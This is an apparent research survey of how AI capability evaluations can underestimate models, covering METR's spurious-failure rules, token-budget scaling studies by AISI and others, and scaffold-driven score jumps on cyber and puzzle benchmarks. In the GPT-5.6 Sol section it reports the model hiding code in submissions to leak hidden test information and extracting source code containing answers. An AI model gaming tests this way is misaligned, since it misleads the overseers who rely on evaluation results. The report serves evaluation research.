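AISI had more trouble with the next step. It suggested defining an "issue" in a transcript as either anything that affects the capability claims an evaluator can make or a spurious failure that slightly more elicitation would fix. But its data did not show which problems different prompts or a different scaffold would fix, and AISI would have had to try those changes to find out. METR's rule has the same difficulty. Its sorting step is supposed to save evaluators from doing all the elicitation themselves,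 but in doubtful cases they can only sort a failure by attempting the fix.

### Ten days with o1-preview

In September 2024, METR published an evaluation of o1-preview and o1-mini, OpenAI's first reasoning models. METR found that the models did not exceed the best public model it had tested, but added that it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities".

METR had about ten days with the models. A few days of work on the scaffold improved performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures still looked fixable at the end. The models also seemed to reason and plan well, which made it harder to trust a low score as a measure of their ability. METR expected its results to be underestimates because the agents' computing time and the staff's time to improve the scaffolds were limited.

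About 70% of the failures by OpenAI's o1 models counted as spurious. A METR researcher cautioned that the organisation used the term broadly, and estimated from earlier models that a small amount of effort would fix about half of such failures. At these rates, if a model completed 40 of 100 tasks, 42 of its 60 failures would be spurious and about 21 of those would be easy to fix. Fixing them could raise the score from 40% to about 61%, provided nothing else went wrong in the repaired runs.

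METR's guidelines would also let the evaluators count all 42 spurious failures as successes, for a score of 82%. That option works well enough when a few runs fail because of a bug. When most failures are spurious, more than half of the final score comes from the evaluators' judgement about what the model would have done. An evaluator in this position has not reached a natural stopping point, and METR's access period ended before it reached one.

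The short access period was a problem by METR's own standards. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, note that METR's resources for pre-deployment testing were far below the level its example protocol called conservative. They also argue that competition encourages developers to keep testing short, because the first to release a product can gain a large advantage.

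Their paper contains a simple mathematical model of what weak testing costs. Let y* be a danger threshold and y_t the model's true level of danger, which is above it. The tests have a sensitivity r(u), the rate at which they detect that a model has reached danger level u. The chance that testing misses the crossing is:

P(miss) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y_t

If the integral equals 3, testing misses the crossing about 5% of the time. Halving the sensitivity at every level raises the chance of a miss to about 22%. The formula would be useful for deciding when to stop if anyone knew r. When Bova and colleagues considered applying it to real evaluations, including METR's, they found it hard to infer the tests' sensitivity from the published results and left the problem to future work.

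### GPT-5.6 Sol and three incompatible scores

Nearly two years later, in June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and tried to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. OpenAI gave METR access to the model's raw reasoning, a setup guide for its own Codex scaffold and a "railfree" version of the model, which presumably refused less. This was more help than outside evaluators often get, and it should have prevented some spurious failures.

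METR detected a higher rate of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold. In some tasks, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated these runs. Counting them as failures, which is METR's usual practice, gave an estimate of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Discarding them left no data for several of the most informative long tasks and gave an estimate of 71 hours (95% confidence interval 13 to 11,400 hours). Counting them as successes gave an estimate of more than 270 hours. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement.

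None of the three treatments is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the run as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with an ability it has not shown. METR's 2024 guidelines cover a simpler case, in which a bug gives a wrong answer a high score. They advise evaluators to change and rerun such a task only if there is a clear bug or if people now find the task much easier than before, because an evaluator could otherwise lower a score by dismissing inconvenient successes.

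Cheating also complicates the search for better methods. METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can influence how often a model cheats. A different prompt might therefore have produced more honest attempts, some of which might have succeeded. In that case, the cheating would resemble a spurious failure, and the evaluators would have needed to do more elicitation before they could learn much from the score.

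Even without cheating, the test suite could not have measured a 71-hour horizon well. Only five of METR's 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Measurement remained difficult after this model. In November 2026, METR described AI R&D-relevant capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the full title of its update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

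METR nevertheless said it did not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol could fully automate AI research and development, or that the model met the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this judgment on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which together suggested that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

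METR had used the trend before, but in that case it also had a usable measurement, which it lacked for GPT-5.6 Sol. In November 2025, METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. The estimate was in line with the trend, and METR judged the model to be a low-risk incremental improvement with no risk-critical changes to its architecture or training incentives.

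The inference is reasonable, since most new models improve modestly on their predecessors and several benchmark scores pointed the same way. But it does not show that anyone had elicited the model's abilities well enough. The benchmark scores came from OpenAI, so they were only as informative as its elicitation was good. The trend consists of scores that evaluators obtained from earlier models with the methods of the time. In a safety test, evaluators most need to catch a model that breaks sharply with the trend, and they cannot do that by assuming the trend has continued.

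### Claude Opus 5.5 and a narrower question

In September 2026, METR assessed whether Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 would now dramatically accelerate AI research and development at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model (METR, 2026). METR had API access for ten business days and used five tasks. One was a restricted version of a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and another tested conceptual reasoning.

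Whether AI has already accelerated Anthropic's research does not depend on finding the model's limits, and evidence such as the company's recent rate of progress bears on it directly. The question about future acceleration still depends on elicitation. The relevant users are Anthropic's own researchers, who probably know the model better than any outsider and have better tools for it. An outside team would have to get about as much out of the model in ten business days as those researchers could over months.

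METR calls the evaluation preliminary and says it was collecting evidence about AI research capabilities, not trying to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. The 2024 guidelines aimed for much more. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model is far from able to replace the company's research scientists and engineers, and that internal measures do not show that AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development. It adds that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination". Consistency is a weak standard here, because a ten-day test that missed much of the model's ability would also have produced findings consistent with the ability being absent.

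## Token budgets and scores that keep rising

Deciding whether a failure has an obvious fix takes judgement, but any evaluator can double a model's token budget and see whether the model does better. A simple stopping criterion could therefore be to raise the budget until the score stops rising. In 2026, researchers at AISI tried this with budgets far above the usual ones, and many of the scores were still rising when the tokens ran out.

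### Seven benchmarks with larger budgets

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) studied inference compute, the computing power a model uses while working on a task, measured in tokens. The main experiment covered three generations of Anthropic's Claude Opus and three of OpenAI's GPT-5 series, released between May 2025 and March 2026.

The six models attempted five benchmarks. FrontierMath contains expert-level mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam has very hard questions from many academic fields. TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro test computer and software tasks, and HealthBench grades answers to medical questions against criteria written by doctors. The researchers added existing AISI data on two cyber benchmarks. Ten models attempted a set of 71 hacking exercises, and five attempted The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack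 on a company network.

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. To let long runs continue, the scaffold used context compaction, which replaced the earlier text with a summary written by the model once the text passed 130,000 tokens. The model could submit up to 999 answers in one run, but the run ended if a second model judged three or more answers in a row to be equivalent, to prevent pointless loops.

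Each model made five attempts at every task under each of two feedback conditions. In one, the feedback after each submission confirmed only that the answer had been saved. In the other, it showed whether the answer was correct (or, for HealthBench, how many points it earned), and the run ended at the first fully correct answer. In both conditions, a run counted as solved if any of its answers was correct.

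The table compares scores at the largest commonly used token budget with scores at the budget McFadyen and colleagues allowed. The last column divides each gain by the size of the budget increase to show what a tenfold increase would bring at the same rate.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
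| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The raw gains are misleading because the token budgets grew by very different amounts. The HealthBench budget grew more than 600-fold with almost no effect on the score, while the SWE-Bench Pro budget less than doubled. TerminalBench gained only 1.3 points, but its score was rising nearly as steeply as FrontierMath's. That estimate is rough because it covers a small range of budgets. The two largest gains also varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only twelve problems.

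The gain from a larger budget also depends on the starting budget. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a later summary of this and related work, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. SWE-Bench Pro gained little in the table because its usual budget was already large. Readers often can't tell where on the curve a published score lies. Of 61 published sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked for their benchmarks, 42 gave no token budget.

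### A test for a plateau

To decide whether a curve had levelled off, McFadyen and colleagues looked at the last doubling of the budget. If y(B) is the score reached within a budget of B tokens, the growth remaining at the cap is:

g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀(2)

Dividing the gain from one doubling by log₁₀(2), about 0.301, gives the gain from a tenfold increase at the same rate. The researchers treated a curve as having plateaued if g was below one percentage point.

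Suppose a model succeeds in 60.0% of its runs within 5 million tokens and 60.4% within its cap of 10 million. Then g is 0.4 divided by 0.301, or about 1.3, and the curve counts as still rising. If the final score were 60.2%, g would be about 0.7 and the curve would count as flat. A curve can therefore gain up to about 0.3 percentage points from the last doubling and still count as flat.

Scores for all six models were still rising on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and scores for all ten models were still rising on the hacking exercises at 50 million. On The Last Ones, scores for three of the five models were still rising at 100 million. The two models whose scores had levelled off were the oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which seems to have got stuck early, and the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, which had already completed most of the steps.

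On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the newer ones generally kept improving. On Humanity's Last Exam, five of the six models levelled off before the cap without feedback, and four did when told whether their answers were correct. Claude Opus 4, for example, levelled off only without feedback. SWE-Bench Pro showed no clear pattern. On HealthBench, every model levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens.

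The cut-off is very small for this amount of data. With 100 tasks and five attempts at each, a model has 500 runs per feedback condition, so each run is worth 0.2 points. The curve counts as flat if one run first succeeds in the second half of its budget, but as rising if two do.

FrontierMath has only 60 runs per model and condition, so a single late success gives g a value of about 5.5, and the curve is flat only if there are no late successes. Even then, growth in the last doubling could be up to 4.9 points, by the same calculation that gave an upper bound of 4.9% for sixty failures in a row. That is about 16 points per tenfold increase, which is more than the average FrontierMath gain in the table. A flat result on so few runs is therefore weak evidence of a plateau. McFadyen and colleagues call their cut-off a descriptive convention and do not propose it as a rule for ending safety tests.

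Some of the curves are also flat because most of the runs had already ended. Without feedback, at least 92% of the runs on FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro, Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench ended because the model kept giving equivalent answers. Almost no HealthBench run used up its 10 million tokens, so a larger cap would have made little difference there. On TerminalBench, where every model's score was still rising, about a third of the runs without feedback used up their budgets. The scaffold prompted the model to try a substantially different approach after each answer, but a different prompt or a more lenient check for repetition might have kept more runs going.

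### Cyber tests with 50 million tokens

Hacking tasks have given the clearest evidence that small token budgets hide abilities. In March 2026, AISI published *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, for which it and the security company Irregular tested older and newer models with unusually large budgets. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

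AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. If that pattern holds, the plateau test will keep failing however large the budget. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. That is about 5.4 points per doubling, and at that rate the model would reach 50% at roughly 660 million tokens.

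Such a run would not be very expensive. AISI's runs with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most, so a run thirteen times as long would cost less than $800 at the same rates. Scores must level off eventually because they can't exceed 100%, but an evaluator who stops at 50 million tokens doesn't know at what budget that happens.

The token budget also affects estimates of a model's time horizon on cyber tasks. For the best current models, AISI's estimate rises from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. AISI bases these estimates on an 80% success rate, rather than the 50% METR uses.

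AISI had earlier estimated, using the smaller budget, that time horizons on these tasks were doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, going from 2 hours to 14 would take about 13 months, so the choice of budget alone makes as much difference as a year of progress. For models released over the past year, the trend is also about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Someone forecasting from the smaller budget would probably expect models to cross a capability threshold later than they will.

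This is probably because longer tasks need more tokens. Across 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens any tested model had used to succeed with the time a person would need. A model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week of work. The trend is noisy, but it means a fixed token cap tends to cut off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones that matter most for safety.

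### Minimum informative budgets

AISI is trying to turn these curves into a practical rule by looking for "minimum informative budgets", which are large enough that extra tokens no longer extend a model's reach, meaning the number and difficulty of tasks it can solve at all. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within reach if a model solved it in at least two independent runs, which excludes most lucky successes.

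Suppose a model solves 40 of 71 hacking tasks with 5 million tokens, 46 with 10 million, 47 with 20 million and 47 with 40 million. An evaluator might conclude that 20 million is the minimum informative budget for this model and these tasks. The evaluator could then treat a low score at 20 million as evidence about the model's ability, whereas a low score at 5 million might only mean that the model ran out of tokens.

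This would be better than choosing a budget by habit, and it would adapt to each new model. But the evaluator can show that 20 million tokens are enough only by also running the model with 40 million. AISI is working on ways to forecast results at large budgets from runs with smaller ones, which would take less compute but add the risk that the forecast is wrong.

Reach can also miss abilities that matter to an attacker. If a model solves a task 20% of the time, its chance of succeeding at least twice in five runs is only about 26%. The task would usually count as out of reach, although an attacker who could try twenty times would almost certainly succeed. More repeats reduce this problem, and a tool like optstop can help decide how many to run at a given budget.

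Scores can also stop rising and then start again, which is a harder problem. AISI estimates that The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model it tested completed the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who counted only complete attacks would have seen a plateau, with a score of zero at both 10 million and 20 million tokens. Giving credit for each step shows progress earlier, but many dangerous tasks have no such list of steps.

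AISI and Irregular also describe choosing the budget that minimizes the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Suppose 100 short attempts cost $200 and produce 10 successes, at $20 each, while 100 long attempts cost $1,000 and produce 20, at $50 each. This method would choose the shorter budget, even though the longer one doubles the success rate. That is the wrong choice for a safety test if an attacker would pay $50 per success.

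### Plateaus that newer models have outgrown

An evaluator in 2024 could have had good reasons to settle on a much smaller budget. METR gave its GPT-4 agents 500,000 tokens, which it intended to be at least ten times what an efficient solution would need. It also worked out how the agents would have done with smaller budgets, and found that their success rates levelled off by 500,000 tokens, which supported its choice.

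Two years later, the newest models AISI tested were still improving at 50 million tokens, a hundred times as many. Some of the difference may come from the tests, since METR used moderately easy tasks and simpler scaffolds. The experiment by AISI and Irregular is better evidence because it gave older and newer models the same type of scaffold. The newer models kept improving at budgets where the older ones had begun to level off. According to AISI, many earlier models struggled to keep track of their work, recover from mistakes and plan ahead, so extra tokens mostly raised the cost.

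Data from other fields show a similar shift. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) grouped models by half-year of release and compared their scores on several public benchmarks at different levels of token use. He found diminishing returns in every period, but the number of tokens at which scores peaked generally grew over time. His curves combine the best scores of different models, so they don't show where any single model's scores level off.

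These results make it hard to apply one model's token budget to the next. A rule that 500,000 tokens were enough would have been provisional even if it was correct for METR's agents, because METR could not have predicted from those agents' flat curve how much a later model would gain from more tokens. A minimum informative budget set today is provisional for the same reason.

### When more tokens do not help

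A model that fails at its token limit may be unable to solve the task even with more tokens. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports tests by government institutes on two unnamed models. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, one model reached its limit in about 81% of its failed attempts, but doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens barely changed its success rate.

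Seah and colleagues concluded that the model was using its tokens unproductively. The other model rarely reached the limit because it tended to use a tool for giving up. Both models reached diminishing returns before 1 million tokens. An evaluator who counted only how often a model ran out of tokens would have misread both results.

Cybench scores do rise with budget for some models. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, set budgets in dollars and found that the open-weight model DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 76.1% of the challenges with $0.80 per attempt and 86.4% with $2.10. The two teams used different set-ups, but their differing results are a good reason not to call a benchmark flat after testing only one or two models.

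Kassianik and colleagues then gave the same model a defensive task, in which it searched security logs to work out how an attack had happened. Doubling its budget from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score from 73.0% to only 73.9%. They attribute good results on this task more to careful use of the search tools than to long reasoning. But a gain of 0.9 points from one doubling is equivalent to 3.0 points per tenfold increase, so this curve would still count as rising under the one-point cut-off. The difference could also be due to chance, because each budget was tested in separate runs.

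Extra effort sometimes produces better answers that nobody can identify. *InfoOrgBench* (2026) tests whether models can organise scattered information. For one OpenAI model, neither a higher reasoning setting, which used 12% more tokens, nor combining three runs raised the average score. Using the reference answer to choose the best of the three runs added 4.5 points. An attacker often has something like a reference answer because a successful break-in is obvious, but someone who asks for an unfamiliar chemical procedure may not know which of three versions is right.

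### What a flat curve establishes

If a curve has levelled off over enough runs, the evaluator can reasonably say that more tokens of the same kind, up to the tested cap, would have added little. That largely rules out a short budget as the explanation for a low score, but only for the model, protocol and set of tasks tested.

The same number of tokens can give a much higher score when the evaluator splits them across several attempts. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues compared one attempt of 5 million tokens with ten separate attempts of 500,000, counting a question as solved if any attempt got it right. The average score rose from 41.7% to 60.6%, although most of the single-attempt score curves had levelled off. Grading errors can't explain much of the increase, because the grading model almost never accepted a wrong answer.

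The increase was even larger on HealthBench, from 50.1% to 78.4%, using a version of the score that marked each answer pass or fail. But HealthBench's grading was much noisier, and taking the best of ten attempts favours answers that received a lucky grade, so some of the increase is probably not real.

Splitting the budget is not always better. It added less than three points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, and three of the newest models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with one long one. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems with up to 100 million tokens and found that all of them kept improving, but that the gains from continuing a session eventually fell below the gains from starting new ones. An evaluator could use that point to decide when to start a new session, but reaching it would not show that further elicitation was useless.

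A model's score can also level off because the model has stuck with a poor approach. *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang et al., 2026) studied agents that had ten hours to train a small language model to do better on a test. The agents were good at fixing bugs and adjusting settings, but they rarely reconsidered their strategy, such as the training method or the source of the data. They changed strategy in only 2.1% of 3,557 pairs of consecutive training runs.

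Lim and colleagues separate the effects of strategy and execution with a simple formula. Let V be the score an agent obtained, V*(s₁) the best score possible with its first strategy, and V* the best score possible with any strategy. For an agent that never changes strategy:

V* − V = [V* − V*(s₁)] + [V*(s₁) − V]

Suppose an agent scores 58% using its first strategy, which could reach 60% at best, while a different strategy could reach 80%. Of the 22-point gap, 20 points come from the choice of strategy and two from imperfect execution. More tokens might recover the two points, but the score would then stop rising at 60%, still 20 points below what the other strategy could reach.

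The experiments fit this description. On problems from a hard mathematics competition, about 14 million extra tokens brought one more correct answer, which could have been chance. In another test, the researchers copied an agent's work partway through. They let the original continue while a person told the copy to switch strategy. With the same remaining budget, the copy did better on all three benchmarks, by up to 17.44 points.

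These agents' task was to train models, so the effect may differ in size in a test for dangerous abilities. But in this experiment a single instruction achieved what millions of extra tokens did not. An evaluator whose curve has levelled off can stop extending runs of the same kind, but should try different prompts, scaffolds and strategies before treating the score as the model's limit.

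## Higher scores from the same model with later or better methods

When evaluators change the prompt or scaffold but not the model's weights, any rise in the score must come from the new method, its tools or a change in scoring. Researchers have published such before-and-after scores since at least 2022, and some of the rises are very large. These comparisons are the best available evidence of how much a reasonable-looking test can miss, although the cause of the rise varies.

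### One added sentence

*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) tested text-davinci-002, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, on arithmetic word problems. Given only the question, the model solved 17.7% of the MultiArith problems and 10.4% of the harder GSM8K problems. The researchers then added "Let's think step by step", let the model write out its reasoning, and asked for the final answer in a second prompt. The scores rose to 78.7% and 40.7%. Both pairs of scores come from the same paper, so the rise doesn't reflect a gap in time between the tests.

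The added words contain no arithmetic, so the ability must already have been in the weights. The new prompt was not the best method available either, since the same model reached 93.0% and 48.7% when the prompt also included eight worked examples.

Some of the low scores were due to the wording of the prompt. On StrategyQA, a test of commonsense reasoning, the model scored 12.7% with one wording of the request for an answer and 54.3% with another. Step-by-step reasoning did not improve on the higher score. An evaluator who saw only the 12.7% might have concluded that the model had little common sense, when it was mostly failing to give its answer in the expected form.

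### Security tests in 2023 and 2024

In April 2024, Meta published *CYBERSECEVAL 2*, which tested, among other things, whether models could exploit flaws in short programs. The models did badly, and Meta concluded that they were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence in their present state. About two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, reran two groups of these tests with a scaffold called Naptime. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.05 to 1.00 on one group and from 0.16 to 0.76 on the other. Barnett and Thiergart's example of a large jump comes from this rerun.

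Meta's test gave the model a program's source code and required it to answer without reasoning first. Naptime let the model reason, look through the code, run scripts and watch the program in a debugger, for up to 16 steps per attempt. It also checked each answer automatically. Glazunov and Brand reported intermediate results for GPT-4 Turbo that separate the effects of some of these changes. They found that some memory-corruption programs contained an unintended easy solution, and the last column gives the scores after they removed it.

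| Set-up | Buffer overflow | Memory corruption | Memory corruption, easy solution removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's prompt, one attempt | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Meta's prompt, one attempt, better crash detection | not applicable | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Meta's prompt, 20 attempts (crash detection as above) | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, one attempt | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, 20 attempts | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.55 |

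The scaffold clearly caused the gain on the buffer-overflow tests, since a single attempt with Naptime beat 20 attempts without it. On the memory-corruption tests, only part of the gain came from the scaffold. Better crash detection doubled the original score without any change to what the model did. With the easy solution removed and 20 attempts both with and without Naptime, the scaffold raised the score from 0.32 to 0.55.

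The scaffold raised scores much less for weaker models. On the buffer-overflow tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.19 in 20 attempts with Meta's prompt and 0.21 with Naptime. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.26 with Naptime, but up to 0.72 when the prompt stated that there was a flaw to exploit, so Naptime had not elicited its best performance either. Glazunov and Brand still thought that models needed to improve substantially before they could affect the daily work of security researchers, so Meta's practical conclusion may have been right even though its scores were far too low.

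*InterCode* (2023) introduced InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 high-school-level hacking challenges. GPT-4 solved 40 of them in the original tests. In March 2024, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 1.0 had solved 24 of 81, and in September a scaffold called EnIGMA reached 72 of 100. In December, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues reported 81 of 85 in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024).

Both the model and the list of tasks changed over this series, although it is often cited as evidence of under-elicitation. Turtayev and colleagues left out 15 challenges, mostly because these depended on web resources that were no longer available. Their best result used two models, with OpenAI's o1-preview making the plans and GPT-4o carrying them out.

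The fairer comparison is within their own paper. With a basic scaffold, GPT-4o solved 26 of the 85 challenges in one attempt and 43 in ten attempts. With a better scaffold, it solved 79 in five attempts while doing its own planning. The basic scaffold showed the model only the first 500 characters of each result and stopped it after ten actions. Agents often found the answer but ran out of turns before submitting it. Turtayev and colleagues let the model see far more of each result, gave it up to 30 turns and had it write down its reasoning before each action.

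Some of the successes may reflect memorization, since the researchers could not rule out that the models had seen part of the set in training. When they told an agent to submit answers without solving the challenges, it got nine right, though seven of those challenges were probably just easy. They still believed the improvement was genuine. A model that has memorized an answer can give it with either scaffold, so memorization alone is unlikely to explain a rise from 26 to 79.

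### Open contests

Outsiders may find methods that an evaluator's own staff miss. Petrov and Volkov (2025) tried to make use of this in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*. Their organisation, Palisade Research, had spent five weeks raising GPT-4o's score on InterCode-CTF. In March 2025, it invited other teams to enter AI agents in a 48-hour hacking contest with 20 challenges and $7,500 in prizes.

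Palisade had used trials of the scaffold from its InterCode work to choose challenges that it expected an AI to solve about half the time. In the contest, that scaffold solved 14 challenges. Four of the seven agents solved 19, including one that Palisade had built by giving Claude Code, Anthropic's ready-made coding tool, a prompt for this kind of challenge. One of the other three came from a team that had spent about 500 hours on its scaffold, and another came from a participant who had spent 17 hours.

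The maximum score was 20, so the contest could not show whether the extra 483 hours had improved the scaffold. A second contest, with 62 challenges, began five days after the first ended. The 500-hour scaffold solved 20 and Palisade's version of Claude Code solved five. About two-thirds of the challenges required the agent to interact with another machine, which Palisade's scaffold was not designed to do. An evaluator who had seen only the first contest would have had good reason to think the two agents were equally strong.

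These contests are weaker evidence about fixed weights than the earlier cases, because teams chose their own models as well as their scaffolds. They are useful for showing how much results vary between competent teams.

An evaluator could offer a prize for a higher score and stop eliciting if nobody claims it. This would bring in methods the evaluator had not thought of, but an unclaimed prize is informative only if capable people tried to win it. Petrov and Volkov invited nine security start-ups to enter, and none accepted, although one uninvited start-up entered. An open contest is also a poor way to test for the most dangerous abilities, since the winning entry would be a working method for bringing them out.

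### Combined models and restored memory

A more recent case comes from ARC-AGI-2, a puzzle benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize in which a model must infer a rule from a few coloured grids and apply it to a new one. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that Land built alone over several months. It scored 72.9% on a set of puzzles that ARC Prize keeps private. In February 2026, the benchmark's leaderboard also listed OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at 52.9% and its more expensive Pro version at 54.2%.

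The system collects up to 29 candidate solutions to each puzzle from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Some come from a text version of the puzzle, some from a slightly distorted image and some from code. GPT-5.2 then reads all the reasoning and picks two answers, the number the benchmark allows. The system cost $38.99 per puzzle, compared with $1.90 for GPT-5.2 alone.

On the public puzzles, at least one candidate was correct for 144 of 167 test grids, and the system got 128 right. Land calculates that the judging step got seven more grids right than taking the most common answers would have. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from asking several models in several ways. His figures do not show what GPT-5.2 would have scored in the same system without the other two models.

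ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small games whose rules the model has to discover by playing. On 29 July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with ARC Prize's official harness, or scaffold, and 38.3% after two changes. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages when the record grew too long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the oldest messages instead of dropping them, as it does in its own products. The changes also cut the model's output tokens to about a sixth.

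OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize later found a similar effect. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for a newer model under two harnesses on the same day. Astra scored at most 62.7% with the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. It scored up to 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which preserves its private reasoning and summarises long histories. Those scores come from different reasoning settings, but with both harnesses at the maximum setting, Astra still scored 98.6% with the Provider Adapter and 62.7% with the Standard harness. The Provider Adapter run also cost about a third less.

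This led to misleading press coverage. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored on the private games. Sol had used a standard harness, so the comparable figure for Astra was 62.7%.

### Hidden ability or added work

Some of these gains may come from the added system rather than from the model's hidden ability. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) investigates this by keeping the model's weights fixed and running it many times on the same tasks, first with an initial scaffold and then with an improved one. For each scaffold, it estimates the chance of at least one success in k attempts.

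Suppose the model solves a task in 5% of attempts with the initial scaffold and 60% with the improved one. The initial scaffold would have about a 95% chance of at least one success in 60 attempts, so the improved scaffold has mainly made an existing ability more reliable. If the initial scaffold never succeeds, however many attempts it gets, the improved one has probably added a new ability.

By this test, Naptime added something. In 20 attempts with Meta's prompt, GPT-4 Turbo found only partial solutions to the buffer-overflow tests, and Glazunov and Brand expected its score to level off at about 0.50 with further attempts. Naptime's tools let the model calculate exactly and learn from what the program did, neither of which it could do in a single reply.

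The test is less convincing for GPT-4o on InterCode-CTF. The model failed to solve 42 of the 85 challenges in ten attempts with the basic scaffold, and some of these failures may be due to the scaffold, since no number of attempts can make up for output that it never shows the model. The result depends heavily on the initial scaffold, and if that scaffold is bad enough, almost any improvement will look like a new ability.

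The ARC-AGI-3 gains are the easiest to credit to the models, because the better settings mostly gave them back their own reasoning. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a scaffold that let it write and run code, and attributes those results to the model and its tools together. Land's system is harder to classify, since a correct answer from Claude isn't evidence of what GPT-5.2 can do.

A fair comparison also needs the rest of the test to stay the same. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models improve scaffolds, fixes the target model, the environment and the checking program, and keeps the final tasks hidden during the search. Most of the older cases fail at least one of these conditions.

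The source of a gain matters mainly to a developer deciding on safeguards. If a model becomes dangerous only with help from a second, hosted model, the second model's developer may be able to withdraw that help. But anyone can add a debugger or a longer memory.

### What happens to a finding of "enough"

A later score can undermine an earlier finding, either because the first test missed known methods or because someone invented a better method afterwards.

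Most of these cases involve missed methods. Reasoning prompts, tools and repeated attempts were familiar when Meta published its tests, and Project Zero had been working on Naptime since mid-2023. Turtayev and colleagues call their methods simple and well known. OpenAI was already using both ARC-AGI-3 settings in its products. The 2022 step-by-step prompt comes closest to a new invention, but it built on earlier research that used worked examples.

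This is fairly encouraging, because a better search could have found these gains at the time. METR's rule might have caught several of them, since an agent that already has the answer but runs out of turns has clearly failed for a spurious reason. But reading transcripts does not always reveal whether a failure is spurious. OpenAI says that both it and ARC Prize examined its model's attempts at the games, and that at first the model did not look very bright to either of them. OpenAI traced much of the model's confusion to the harness only after looking more closely.

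The problem also affects developers' pre-release tests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), third parties have reportedly used scaffolds to reveal greater cyber abilities in some models than pre-deployment tests had measured. A developer may therefore wrongly conclude at release that it has done enough elicitation, and learn of the error only when someone else publishes a higher score.

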